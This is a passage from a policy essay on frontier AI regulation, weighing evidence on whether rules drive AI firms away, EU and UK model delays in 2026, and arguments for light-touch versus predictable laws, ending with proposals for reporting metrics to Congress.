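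There is little direct evidence on whether AI companies leave places with strict rules. Bores points out in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that Wall Street did not move to Delaware when New York adopted cybersecurity rules. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, and banks had many other reasons to stay in New York, but his example shows that modest documentation requirements don't necessarily drive an industry away.

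*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research center GovAI, found no publicly released model that a developer delayed or withheld in either place in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that one reason may be greater certainty about how data protection law applies to AI. The result was the same in the UK, which has no frontier AI law, so the EU's AI Act does not seem to have kept models away during those months. But the European Commission could not enforce the Act's duties for these models until August, so a count for 2027 would be a better test. The worst interruption came in June, when the US government's export order took Fable 5 offline in both Europe and the US.

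Europe also builds fewer frontier models than the United States. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, partly attributes Europe's difficulties to a lack of infrastructure and private finance for AI start-ups. It describes compliance costs and uncertainty about how officials will apply the AI Act as additional problems.

### A light touch or a predictable one?

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) contrasts the Trump administration's preference for light regulation with SB 53. After Democrats won control of the next Congress, Londono, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a presidential veto could lead to a light-touch law. Londono thinks such a law could address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

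The strongest argument for light regulation is that officials are likely to regulate the wrong thing and then find the rule hard to remove. Rinehart points out that developers already add filters and monitoring outside the model, while legislators concentrate on the model. He also argues that the real obstacle to building a chemical or biological weapon is getting the materials, so governments should control those. The losses from a bad rule would be hard to see because they would include apps that nobody launched. A government that waits can also learn from other countries' mistakes.

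Rinehart's point about materials does not apply to hacking, because an attacker needs only a computer. Developers' own precautions also failed repeatedly in 2026, and the failures harmed companies that had never agreed to take part in a test. A light-touch law would need to protect such outsiders, for instance by requiring incident reports and isolated test environments, neither of which would hold back a finished product.

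Supporters of firmer rules argue that predictability helps business. In 2018, the European Commission called for a "predictable" framework that would serve companies as well as citizens (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). A hospital may be more willing to buy an AI system if it knows which tests the system passed and who is responsible for a failure. Investors can plan for a 30-day review more easily than for an unexplained shutdown like that of Fable 5.

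This argument also lacks good measurements. The shutdown shows that having no licensing law does not guarantee predictability, but not that a licensing law would increase investment. A detailed law can be unpredictable too, as the disputes over whether the AI Act covers testing show.

Congress could collect better evidence at little cost by having developers report how many staff hours they spend on each duty and how many days each release waits for a decision. CAISI could publish the totals, along with the number of new companies that reach the frontier each year and the number of models that developers withhold from a market. Legislators could then use these figures when deciding whether to renew a threshold or an exemption.
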